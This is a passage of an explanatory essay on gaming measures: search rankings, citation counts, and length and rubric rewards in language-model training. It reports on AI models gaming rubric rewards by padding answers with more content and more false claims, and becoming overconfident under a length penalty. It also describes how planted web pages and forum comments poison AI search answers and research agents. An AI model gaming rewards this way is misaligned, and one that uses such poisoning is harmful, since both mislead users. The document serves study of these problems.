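The documentation gave no weights and did not establish which attributes Google used for ranking. Some may have been experiments or leftovers. Readers learned that paying people to click on a result might be worth trying, but not how many clicks would be enough or which other signals would cancel them out. They could not easily find out by experiment either. Unlike a writer on the invented question-and-answer site, who sees each score at once, a website owner sees only a position, which may take weeks to reflect a change and also moves when competitors edit their pages or Google alters the formula. Still, producers could use the list to decide what to try, and clicks had better support than most attributes because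 a Google vice president had testified about a click-based system called Navboost in an American antitrust trial the year before.

### Were the results getting worse?

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), by Janek Bevendorff and colleagues at German universities, is the best-known attempt to measure how all this has affected search results. They followed 7,392 product-review queries, like "best headphones", on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Product reviews attract spam because many pages carry affiliate links, which pay the site a commission when a reader buys something. The researchers measured how heavily each page was optimized for search, how many affiliate links it had and how complex its writing was. For comparison, they ran the same queries through a simpler search engine, built for research, on a large crawl of the web.

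"Is Google Getting Worse?" found that only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate marketing, but most of the reviews that search engines returned did. Pages near the top were on average more optimized, carried more affiliate links, and showed signs of lower text quality. Some spam disappeared when the search companies updated their ranking systems, but the gains tended to be temporary. Google's results improved somewhat over the year of the study, so the findings don't support a simple "yes" to the title's question.

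The study covers only one especially profitable kind of search. An affiliate link does not make a review bad, and simple writing is often good. The comparison with the wider web is more informative because it suggests that the search engines favored optimized commercial pages rather than just reflecting what was on the web. The data end in 2023, before AI-written answers became a standard part of search.

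### From ranking pages to writing answers

Google now evaluates web pages in two stages when it puts an AI-written answer above its results. According to a May 2026 Google guide, its AI features use the ordinary ranking systems to retrieve pages, and a model expands the user's question into several related searches. For example, a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds also triggers searches for the best herbicides and for ways to manage weeds without chemicals. A language model then uses the retrieved pages to write the answer and chooses which ones to cite. Tricks that raise a page's rank therefore still help, and publishers can also try to influence the model through the text of the pages it retrieves.

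In *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*, first released in 2023, Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues named the practice of writing pages for AI answers. They built an answer engine that gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results and asked it for an answer with citations. They had a language model rewrite one of the five pages in one of nine ways, and tested the effect on a collection of 10,000 queries. They measured a page's visibility mainly by the share of the answer's words in sentences that cited it, giving earlier sentences more weight.

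Adding citations, quotations from relevant sources or statistics raised visibility by roughly 30 to 40%, but keyword stuffing did not help. The researchers also optimized all five pages at once, which is closer to what would happen if everyone took the advice. When every page added citations, the fifth-ranked page more than doubled its visibility and the top-ranked one lost about 30%. Visibility here is each page's share of a single answer, so one page can gain only if others lose.

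A correct, relevant statistic can improve a page. But Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much of an AI answer drew on a page, not whether the answer became more accurate.

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about citations. They collected real web pages that disagreed about contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, showed models pages from both sides and recorded which answer the models gave. The answers tended to agree with pages that were closely relevant to the question. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which matter to human readers, made little difference. Adding text that tied a page more explicitly to the question made the page more persuasive to the models.

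The two results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. A page full of figures and quotations gives a model more material to use, so the page may fill more of the answer without changing which side the answer takes. Both teams tested models that are now several generations old, and the effects may differ in size on current models. Google tells site owners that they don't need to write specially for its AI features, but a search company would want people to believe that whether or not it was true.

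### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, tested how little it took to change an AI answer. Germain published a page titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website with few visitors. The page ranked Germain first and cited a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim as fact within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, did not repeat the claim, but may only have been slower to pick up the page.

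Nobody else had written about journalists and hot dogs, so the page had no competition in either stage. It matched the question almost word for word, and no other source contradicted it. Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider reporter, then published a rival page with a different champion, but it did not displace Germain. Other sites had by then repeated his claim, even if only to report that it was false, and Germain thought this was probably the main reason her page failed. If so, the systems were counting mentions of the claim regardless of whether they supported it.

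Google and ChatGPT soon stopped naming Germain as champion, but correcting one answer does not fix the system that produced it. Germain had also invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When Scientific American's interviewer looked them up during the conversation, Google's AI answer described two of them by name.

The trick also works on serious questions. According to Gizmodo's summary of Germain's reporting, Google's AI had repeated a cannabis brand's false statement that its products had no side effects, and had drawn on promotional press releases to answer questions about hair transplant clinics and retirement investments in gold. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* reports that Google told the BBC it keeps its AI answers "99% spam-free". An average over all answers is not very reassuring, because most questions have plenty of good sources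 and manipulation works best where there are few. Such questions are also common. The same article cites Google's statement that about 15% of searches in 2025 were ones it had never seen before.

Readers are also less likely than they used to be to notice when a ranking's publisher has put itself first. Anyone who opens the page from an ordinary search result can see this, but the Pew Research Center found in 2025 that users clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on only 1% of the visits where a summary appeared.

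### Google extends its spam policy

On 15 May 2026 Google changed its definition of spam. An earlier version covered content designed to deceive users or to manipulate Google's search systems "in order to rank highly". The new wording covers techniques for getting content featured prominently, such as "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google's *Latest documentation updates* calls the change a clarification that the policies apply to all of Google Search. Ticong (2026), in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, reports that Google says it already enforced these rules.

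The guide that Google published the same day applies the rule to the expanded searches. An owner who makes a separate page for every variation of a question, mainly to influence rankings or AI answers, breaks the policy on scaled content. The policy again depends on the owner's purpose. Adding sourced statistics to a page because readers want them is allowed, but adding them mainly to sway a model might not be, even though the two pages could be identical.

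Six weeks later Google released a spam update, a change to the systems that detect violations. It ran from 24 to 26 June, worldwide and in every language. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (2026) points out that the update was enforcement under the widened policy. Its effect on AI answers is unknown. Google called it a "normal spam update", according to SEO Sherpa's *Google’s June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out*, and did not disclose a particular target or the share of searches affected. Another spam update followed in August.

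### Do self-promotional lists still work?

The commercial version of Germain's page is the self-promotional list, in which a company ranks the best products in its category and puts its own first. Software companies published many of these lists in 2025, and some sites had hundreds or thousands. The lists also fit Wan and colleagues' finding, since a title such as "best software for selling courses" repeats the user's question.

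The most detailed evidence on whether these lists still work comes from Lily Ray, the SEO consultant whose tip led to Germain's experiment. For *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* (2026), Ray collected Google's AI answers to 100 queries about the best business software of various kinds, on three dates between April and June 2026. An answer cited a company's own list in 323 cases, and in 224 of those (69%) it did not recommend that company. One answer about help-desk software cited a list in which the company Pylon had ranked itself first, but recommended three better-known competitors from the same list.

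Ray concludes that Google has separated the pages it cites from the brands it recommends, and that a small company's list may now help its rivals. The data fit this and other explanations. The rivals were mostly market leaders with many links and mentions elsewhere, so Google might have recommended them anyway. Ray has no comparison with similar companies that published no list, and the first of the three dates is too late to show how the answers looked before any change. The 69% also leaves 99 cases (31%) in which the company was recommended, and for an obscure product that rate might be far higher than it would have been without a list.

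Such lists may also hurt the sites that publish them. From about 20 January 2026, dozens of sites that relied heavily on them began losing visitors from ordinary search. Ray examined more than 40 of these sites and found that most had also mass-produced other pages, some with AI, so the lists may not have caused the losses. John Mueller, who speaks for Google on search, said in an interview in October that lists are not spam in themselves but that building a whole strategy on thousands of them is risky. *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports his comparison with keyword stuffing and white text on a white background, where somebody finds a trick and writes about it, everybody copies it, and by then it is easy to recognize. If that is right, a trick loses its value partly because it becomes popular, though the first companies to use it may still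 gain overall.

### Planted comments

Ray found that the recommended brands were the ones that other people discussed and linked to most. A mention on somebody else's site seems harder to fake than a claim on one's own, as a link did in 1998, but mentions are also what producers are likely to fake next. Google already warns site owners that seeking "inauthentic" mentions is less useful than it might seem.

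In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested whether planted comments can change what research agents recommend. These agents are AI systems that run many searches on a topic and write a report with citations. Roughly a fifth of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where anyone can post, and more than half of those came from Reddit. The same few pages also kept turning up across related searches. In simulations, a short comment planted on one of these pages was often enough to make the agent recommend an unfamiliar name in its report, even though the comment was a tiny part of what the agent read.

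The researchers worked with three open-source agents and changed nothing on the live web. They looked only at what commercial products cite. Attacking those products would have meant publishing false material for real users to find. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's research tool took about 12% of its citations from user-generated pages and that OpenAI's took far less. These figures suggest exposure but do not measure it.

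The team also tried leaving out user-generated pages, screening them with a language model, and checking the finished report for unsupported claims. None of these defenses stopped the attack without making the reports worse. A planted recommendation reads like an honest one, and an agent that ignores forums loses the first-hand experience people post there.

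## Citation counts as a measure of research

Researchers cite earlier papers to credit work they have used, to support a claim or to disagree with someone. A paper with many citations has usually mattered to other people in its field, and anyone can count the citations without reading the paper. Citation counts also seemed fairer than personal judgment, and Baker (2025), in *The corrupting effects of academic citation metrics*, writes that they helped to fight nepotism and bias. But a citation doesn't show that a paper was right, and citation habits differ greatly between fields. Fire and Guestrin (2019), in *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics*, found that the median 2009 paper on microRNA had 47 citations after five years, while the median paper on the metal gallium had two.

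Citation counts affect careers. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues emailed a survey to more than 30,000 academics at ten of the world's highest-ranked universities. Most of the 574 who replied said they considered citations when judging candidates for jobs or promotion, and over 60% of those who did took the figures mainly from Google Scholar, Google's free index of academic papers. Because so few people replied, the survey may overstate how common this is.

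### The impact factor and the h-index

The journal impact factor is a score for a whole journal. According to Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026), Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher developed it to help them choose journals for a new citation index. Clarivate, the company that now runs the index, publishes the scores every June. For 2025 the formula is

impact factor = (citations in 2025 to items published in 2023 and 2024) / (articles and reviews published in 2023 and 2024).

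Suppose a journal published 100 articles in those two years, and papers from 2025 cite them 200 times. Its impact factor is 2.0. If the editor gets authors to add two references to these articles in each of 50 papers appearing in 2025, the count rises to 300 and the impact factor to 3.0. References to the journal's older articles would have no effect, so an editor trying to raise the impact factor would ask for references to recent ones.

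Because the impact factor is an average, a single paper can dominate it. *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (2012) mentions a set of 72 papers from 2008 that received 5,966 citations in 2009, of which 5,624 went to one paper. The average was 83 citations per paper, but without that paper it would have been below five.

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005 as a score for individual researchers. It is the largest number h such that h of a researcher's papers have at least h citations each. A researcher whose eight papers have 20, 12, 8, 6, 5, 5, 3 and 1 citations has an h-index of 5, because six papers have at least five citations but only four have at least six. Another thousand citations to the top paper would not change this. One more citation to each of the two papers with five would raise the index to 6, and the researcher can add both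 by citing those papers in their next one. Seven more citations to the right papers would raise it to 7. *The Hirsch index* points out that self-citation makes the most difference when the index is low, as it generally is for people early in their careers.

### Citations at an editor's request

An editor of the journal *Leukemia* wrote to an author whose paper was close to acceptance, "You cite Leukemia once in 42 references", and asked for more. Rice (2012) quotes the letter in *How journals manipulate the importance of research and one way to fix it* as an example of coercive citation. *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing* (Wilhite and Fong, 2012) measured how common such requests were. It counted a request as coercive if the editor did not say that the paper lacked references, suggested no particular articles or authors, and asked only for citations to the editor's own journal.

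A survey about journal editors pressuring authors to cite the editors' own journals received 6,672 answers from American academics in economics, sociology, psychology and business. The Conversation's *Unethical journals tell academics to pad their papers with citations* reports that 40% knew of the practice and half of those had experienced it. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When journal editors coerce authors to self cite* (2012) reports that 86% of respondents thought it inappropriate, but 57% said they would go along with it. Respondents named 175 of the 832 journals in the study, one of them 49 times.

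The survey relied on people's memories of the previous five years, and those who had received such a request had more reason to answer. Readers of The Scholarly Kitchen also noted that many of the journals had been named only once. A single report could be a misunderstanding, but that is much less likely for a journal named 49 times.

Fong and Wilhite (2017), in *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research*, extended the work to 18 disciplines and received about 12,000 answers to 110,000 surveys. This time respondents named 612 journals. Fong and Wilhite expected coercion to cluster in particular fields because journals compete for rank within their field. When one marketing journal climbs by coercing authors, its rivals fall unless they do the same, but physics journals are unaffected. The 2012 results fit this, since coercion was more common in marketing, management and finance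 than in economics.

Coercion can be hard to tell from ordinary editing. One author showed The Scholarly Kitchen a rejection letter in which the editor inferred from the lack of references to the journal that the paper belonged elsewhere. The judgment may have been sensible, but authors who receive such letters learn to cite the journal before they submit.

### Italy's promotion rules

A 2010 reform in Italy made citation counts a formal condition for promotion. Anyone who wants to become an associate or full professor must first obtain a national qualification. In science, medicine and engineering, a government agency compares each candidate's number of articles, citations and h-index with published thresholds. The first thresholds were the medians for people who already held the post, and candidates had to exceed at least two of the three before a committee would assess their work. Self-citations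 counted, so a candidate who fell slightly short could make up the difference by citing their own papers.

Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for the effect in national data. They calculated what they called a country's inwardness:

inwardness = 100 × (citations from papers with an author in that country) / (all citations to the country's papers).

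Inwardness, the share of a country's citations that come from papers by researchers in that country, captures both self-citation and citations traded between colleagues in the same country, which a check on each person's self-citations would miss. Italy's inwardness rose from 20.62% in 2000 to 30.73% in 2016, with 8.29 percentage points of that increase coming after 2008. Over the same eight years, the average rise in ten other rich countries was about 3.6 points, and Germany had the next largest rise, at 5.47. Italy had the largest rise in 23 of 27 fields.

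Honest research can also raise inwardness. A paper by Italian and French authors counts as domestic for both countries, so more international collaboration would raise inwardness in each. But Italy's collaboration rate stayed low and fairly stable. Italian researchers might instead have moved into narrower specialties where they mostly read one another. Baccini and colleagues had no direct evidence against this, but thought it unlikely that so many fields would have narrowed at once, in one country, just as the rules changed.

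The rise began around 2010, slightly before the new rules applied. The rules could still explain this early rise, because the data assign each citation to the year of the paper that received it, so a self-citation made in 2013 to a paper from 2010 raises the figure for 2010. A bigger problem for this explanation is that the 23 fields include the social sciences and the humanities, where the qualification rules did not use citation counts. Baccini and colleagues advise caution about these fields because their database covers Italian work in them poorly, but the result still suggests that something besides the thresholds may have contributed. An earlier study by Marco Seeber and others provides better evidence on individuals. It found that self-citation in four Italian research areas rose significantly among people who still needed to meet the thresholds.

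### Traded and purchased citations

Researchers or journals can also form a citation cartel, whose members agree to cite one another, so their self-citation rates can still look normal. Wilhite told The Scholarly Kitchen that the 2012 survey had found no sign of cartels among journals, and that self-citation was much easier to organize. Paper mills, companies that sell fake or ready-made papers, can easily arrange mutual citations because they control many papers at once. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* describes an analysis of 416 papers retracted in 2022, over 90% of which came from three mills whose papers frequently cited one another.

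Ibrahim and colleagues showed that a researcher can get citations without friends or a mill. They invented a scientist at an invented university, had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news under the scientist's name, and uploaded them to three preprint servers, which host papers before peer review. Google Scholar soon credited the scientist with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, and listed the profile as the 36th most cited in the field of fake news. Every citation came from the scientist's own papers. Twenty papers that each cite the other 19 would produce both the 380 citations (20 × 19) and the h-index of 19.

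The team then contacted a website that advertised an "H-index & Citations Booster" and paid $300 for 50 citations to ten of the papers. Four papers containing the citations appeared after 33 days and a fifth after 40. Four of the five were in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. If spread evenly, the 50 citations would give a researcher with no other citations an h-index of 5.

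To find real buyers of citations, the team searched 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles for sudden jumps in citations and for papers that cited the same person at least 18 times. They found 114 highly irregular profiles and examined five in detail. On average, 96% of these five researchers' citations in their best year were missing from Scopus, a more selective database, compared with 43% for similar researchers. The team also found a scientist who had received 45 citations from each of 45 papers, all in one year. The search could detect only crude cases, so 114 is not an estimate of how many people buy citations.

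Google had received warnings about this long before. In *The Google Scholar Experiment*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) reported raising citation counts by putting false papers online for Google Scholar to find.

### References to papers that do not exist

In some of the 20 papers, Ibrahim and colleagues also cited nonexistent papers by the fictional scientist. Google Scholar indexed these too and counted the citations to them.

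A language model writing from memory can produce such references by accident, combining a plausible author, title and journal into a citation of a paper that does not exist. The reference still makes the text look well researched, and on the invented question-and-answer site it would count as much as a real one. Reference lists may influence readers of research papers in a similar way. Of the seven features that Fire and Guestrin compared with later citations, the number of references had the strongest correlation, at 0.48. But thorough papers probably have longer lists and also deserve more citations, so the correlation does not show that padding a list attracts citations.

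Compiling a long list of real references used to require at least finding the papers. Paper mills can now avoid that work. In *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, published in July 2026, a journal's editor-in-chief reports that mills used to pay people with doctorates to prepare their articles and now also have AI write them.

Fabricated references should be easier to catch than irrelevant ones, because software can check whether a cited paper exists, but someone has to read the paper to find out whether it supports the claim. The software check can fail if it relies on Google Scholar, which may list a paper only because someone cited it.

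### Has the measure become less valid?

These cases don't show how much worse citation counts have become at identifying good research. To study this, Fire and Guestrin looked for signs of pressure in more than 120 million papers. The average number of authors per paper rose from 1.41 in 1900 to 4.51 in 2014, while average length fell from 14.4 pages in 1950 to 8.4 in 2014. People who began publishing in 2000 produced an average of 4.05 papers in their first ten years, compared with 1.55 for those who began in 1950. The share of papers with at least one self-citation rose from 3.67% in 1950 to 8.29% in 2014. Fire and Guestrin conclude that the usual metrics have become targets and are no longer good measures.

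The trends fit that conclusion, but they would also fit if research had become more collaborative and there was more earlier work to cite. Fire and Guestrin acknowledge that other causes may have contributed. They also had no independent measure of quality, so they could not test whether highly cited work had become worse.

Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, compared the h-index with scientific awards, an independent measure of reputation. For 1,000 highly cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics), they calculated the correlation between rankings by h-index and by number of awards. Averaged over the fields and two databases, the correlation fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. In the Scopus data for physics, it stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010 and then fell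 to 0.00 by 2019.

Growth in the number of papers cannot easily explain this fall. There are now more papers, with longer reference lists, so 100 citations are less impressive than they used to be. But Koltun and Hafner compared rankings, which do not change if everyone's count rises in proportion. Growth could explain the fall only if it raised counts proportionally more for researchers who win fewer awards.

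Longer author lists explain much more. The highly cited physicists in the sample averaged 121 authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019, because large experiments list every member on every paper. The h-index gives each of them full credit for every citation. Koltun and Hafner also tested a version called h-frac, which divides a paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the index. If the eight papers in the earlier example had four authors each, the top three would count for 5, 3 and 2 citations, and the researcher's h-frac would be 2. The correlation between h-frac and awards was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019, so it did not decline. Since both versions use the same citations, citations evidently still helped predict who would win awards.

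Giant physics collaborations explain only part of the h-index's decline, which was still sharp when Koltun and Hafner left out everyone who averaged more than 100 coauthors. Some of the growth in ordinary author lists is gaming. In Fong and Wilhite's surveys, 35.5% of respondents said they had added an author who contributed little, most often the head of the laboratory. Adding an author doesn't lower the other authors' h-index, but it reduces everyone's share under h-frac.

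The awards data provide little evidence about faked citations. Another 50 citations would be of little use to someone among the thousand most cited people in a field, but they might help someone close to a promotion threshold. Awards are also an imperfect standard, because juries can see citation counts. And researchers have not yet had as much incentive to game h-frac as the h-index, since few people's careers depend on it.

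*Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality*, a 2022 study, examined individual papers in psychology and neuroscience. It found no meaningful relation between citation counts or impact factors and errors in reported statistics, the strength of the evidence, or whether results held up when others repeated the work. But the study did not establish that citations had ever tracked these qualities, so they may always have been a weak cue instead of one that gaming ruined.

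### What the indexes do about it

Clarivate's main sanction is to withhold a journal's impact factor for a year. For each journal suppressed for self-citation, Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists the share of citations in its score that come from the journal itself, and how far its rank changes without them. Clarivate also penalizes journals for trading citations with each other, a separate offense it calls "citation stacking".

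Clarivate suppressed 33 journals in 2020, all for self-citation, but only three in 2022 and four in 2023. The number rose to 17 in 2024, which Retraction Watch's *Seventeen journals lose impact factors for suspected citation manipulation* (2024) attributes partly to the addition of 7,200 journals to the reports. It reached 20 in 2025, including four for citation stacking, according to Retraction Watch (2025). These counts depend on which journals Clarivate covers and where it sets its limits, as well as on how much manipulation there is.

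Suppression affects very few journals. The 2026 reports cover 22,643 titles, according to KTU Library's *Clarivate Analytics Journal Metrics for 2025 and a Webinar* (2026), so suppressing 20 would affect fewer than one in a thousand. Academics in Fong and Wilhite's surveys named 612 of about 16,000 journals, or nearly 4%, for coercing authors. The two figures measure different things, since one improper request does not distort a journal's rank, but the gap suggests that an editor who coerces authors only occasionally runs little risk of suppression.

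In 2025 Clarivate also stopped counting citations to retracted papers. The change affected 1% of journals, and none lost its impact factor as a result. The rule can help only after a journal retracts a paper, and most suspect papers have not been retracted. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, published in January 2026, cites an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected paper-mill articles over 20 years. The largest cleanup it mentions, by the publisher Wiley, removed nearly 11,000.

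Removing a journal from the index, or threatening to, is a stronger measure. Clarivate dropped the medical journal *Cureus* from its index. It also suspended indexing of *Heliyon*, a very large journal, but lifted the suspension after an internal audit and more than 650 retractions (Retraction Watch, *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions*). Clarivate can also exclude researchers from its annual highly cited list if their publication or citation patterns look abnormal.

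Google Scholar did much less to counter manipulation in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. It did not flag the invented scientist's profile, and it kept counting citations from the fake papers after one of the preprint servers deleted them. Someone who buys citations can therefore keep them even after the papers that are evidence of the manipulation have been removed.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that citation indexes publish a measure of how concentrated a researcher's citations are. The score is the largest n such that n papers each cite the researcher at least n times, multiplied by the share of all the researcher's citations that come from those papers. No Nobel laureate in their data scored above 2, while four scientists involved in public scandals all scored above 5. A high score is only a reason to look more closely, since a pioneer's work can attract many citations from the same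 papers. Citation sellers could lower their customers' scores by spreading 50 citations over 50 papers instead of five, though they would need many more papers.

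## Answer length in the training of language models

A journal editor who coerces authors into citing the journal waits a year or more to see the effect on the impact factor. A language model in training gets much faster feedback, because a reward model scores many thousands of its answers in a single run. This training often teaches the model to write longer answers. Researchers have proposed many corrections, so answer length also provides some of the best evidence on what happens after an evaluator stops rewarding a cue.

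### How a mild preference produces much longer answers

People who compare two answers often choose the longer one, and they are often right to, because it covers more of the question. A reward model fitted to these choices gives weight to whatever helps predict which answer people chose. Length is easy to detect, whereas recognizing an error takes knowledge of the subject.

Suppose the longer of two answers wins 60% of the time and is typically 100 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of a word). If length were the only feature, the Bradley–Terry formula would fit these choices by scoring the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher. The reward model would then add about 0.4 points for every extra 100 tokens.

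That is a mild preference, but training can amplify it enormously, even with the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The best possible balance between reward and drift is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.1, an extra 100 tokens multiplies an answer's relative probability by e⁴, or about 55. If the starting model's answers averaged 200 tokens and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50, the trained model's answers would average about 300. At β = 0.02 they would average about 700. Real runs usually stop before they reach this balance, and real reward models respond to much more than length. Even so, a preference that is barely noticeable in a single comparison can have a large effect on the trained model.

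In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied three settings to see how much of the benefit of RLHF came from longer answers. They compared answers of similar length from before and after training, and found that most of the rise in reward came from a shift to longer answers. Models they trained with a reward for length alone achieved most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had brought. However, a language model judged that improvement, and it may have shared the reward models' bias toward long answers. After testing a range of countermeasures, Singhal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which had learned this bias from the preference data.

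### Correcting a leaderboard for length

AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, uses a model judge to compare a language model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and reports how often the language model wins. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) showed that simply asking a model for shorter or longer answers could change its win rate. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4, won 22.9% of comparisons with its own normal answers when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be verbose.

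Their correction uses a logistic regression to predict the judge's choice from the model, the question and the difference in length between the two answers. Setting that difference to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would have won if both answers had been equally long. With this correction, the concise version had a win rate of 41.9% and the verbose version 51.6%. The concise answers still did worse, either because some bias remained or because they left out something useful.

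The correction also brought AlpacaEval closer to human opinion. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.93 to 0.98. This suggests that the judge had favored length more than the voters did. The corrected ranking may still have been biased, because voters can favor length too, and the Arena's operators later developed their own correction for length and formatting.

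### Rubrics that pay for added content

Many developers now train models with rubrics instead of a single overall score. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question, and a model judge decides whether an answer meets each one. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. This reward seems harder to game with padding than a single score, since meaningless text meets no criteria.

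Most rubric criteria reward the presence of something in an answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI sorted 12,956 criteria for 500 questions. Criteria that reward the presence of content, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that require the absence of something, such as false statements, carried 8.6%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the figures were 76.1% and 22.5%. Listing what a good answer should mention is far easier than listing every way an answer might go wrong.

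Mahmoud and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The weighted share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest gain on safety disclaimers (25.6% to 60.4%). The share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. To separate the effect of training from differences between questions, the researchers compared answers to the same question at eight stages of training. Longer answers met more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.525), but length had almost no correlation with meeting absence criteria.

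These are correlations, as Mahmoud and colleagues point out, so they don't prove that the rubrics' imbalance made the answers longer. Testing that would require training the same model again with different weights.

An invented rubric with nine presence criteria and one criterion against false statements, each with a weight of 1, illustrates the incentive. Adding a paragraph that meets two more presence criteria but contains the answer's first false statement raises the reward by 2/10 and lowers it by 1/10, for a net gain of 0.1. If the criterion against false statements had a weight of 3, the total weight would be 12, and the same paragraph would lower the reward by 1/12.

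*Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes such a fix. A language model reads each rubric and either raises or keeps the weight of every absence criterion. An answer that breaks the criterion should lose at least as many points as it could gain by meeting more of the presence criteria that the absence criterion counterbalances. A criterion such as "no unsafe instructions" may end up with several times the highest weight in the original rubric. The judge must still notice the error, though, and confirming that an answer contains no false statements is harder than confirming that it mentions a symptom.

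### When longer answers really are better

Corrections for length can go too far, because an answer may be long for a good reason. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) argues that judges with a rubric reward the content of long answers, not their length. Six model judges graded six sets of answers. One language model wrote three of the sets, with answers of about 230 characters, and another wrote the other three, with answers of about 520. Among answers to the same question, the rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge, which looks like a strong bias. But the shorter sets averaged 0.875 and the longer ones 0.868, and the best and worst sets were both among the shorter ones.

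On this account, the longer answers to a given question scored higher because they met more criteria, whereas the second model just used more words to make the same points. The comparison cannot rule out a bias toward length. If the wordier model wrote slightly worse answers and the judges gave it some credit for length, the averages could still match. No one had trained either model against these judges.

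In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, training added content to answers but lowered their rated quality. Three stronger models compared answers from before and after training without seeing the rubrics. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating for completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80 and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. As answers to a question met more presence criteria, they made more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The longer answers apparently contained more errors simply because they made more claims.

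A blanket penalty on length would therefore remove useful material along with padding. It can also affect cues other than length.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested a simple penalty on length. They subtracted it from the reward model's score during training:

reward = reward-model score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

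The penalty for each extra token is 0.04 points at λ = 4 and 0.08 points at λ = 8. The model being trained was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored its answers. The questions came from UltraFeedback, a public data set. The training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Training ran for 600 steps at λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value, for 12 runs in all.

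As λ rose from 0 to 8, the penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions answered in its own words, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. The probability that a randomly chosen right answer carried more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% to 65%, where 50% would be no better than guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, did not change.

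Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, meaning that penalizing one cue shifts the optimization pressure to another. They suggest that confidence in particular should rise because hedges and qualifications take up space and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Deleting "perhaps" therefore saves tokens and can also raise the reward-model score.

In the control runs without the penalty (λ = 0), confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty must have caused the changes. How it caused them is less certain. A model that has to be brief may have less room to work out a fact before giving an answer, which could lower accuracy even if the reward model's scores did not depend on confidence. The unchanged MMLU result suggests that the model had not lost its knowledge in general, but it is compatible with either explanation.

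The penalty may also have been larger than necessary. Lamparth and colleagues chose λ in advance rather than fitting it to the weight the reward model gave to length. At λ = 8, cutting an answer from 204 to 170 tokens is worth 2.7 points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of that size corresponds to a 94% chance of being preferred. A penalty that only canceled the reward model's preference for length might do less harm. The experiment used one small language model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may well differ with other models.

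### Why removing a weight does not remove the pressure

A more careful correction would estimate the weight on length and subtract exactly that amount. Researchers usually do this on test data, a fixed collection of answers that the reward model has scored. They fit a weighted sum of cues to the scores and take out the part due to length:

corrected reward = original reward − g × length,

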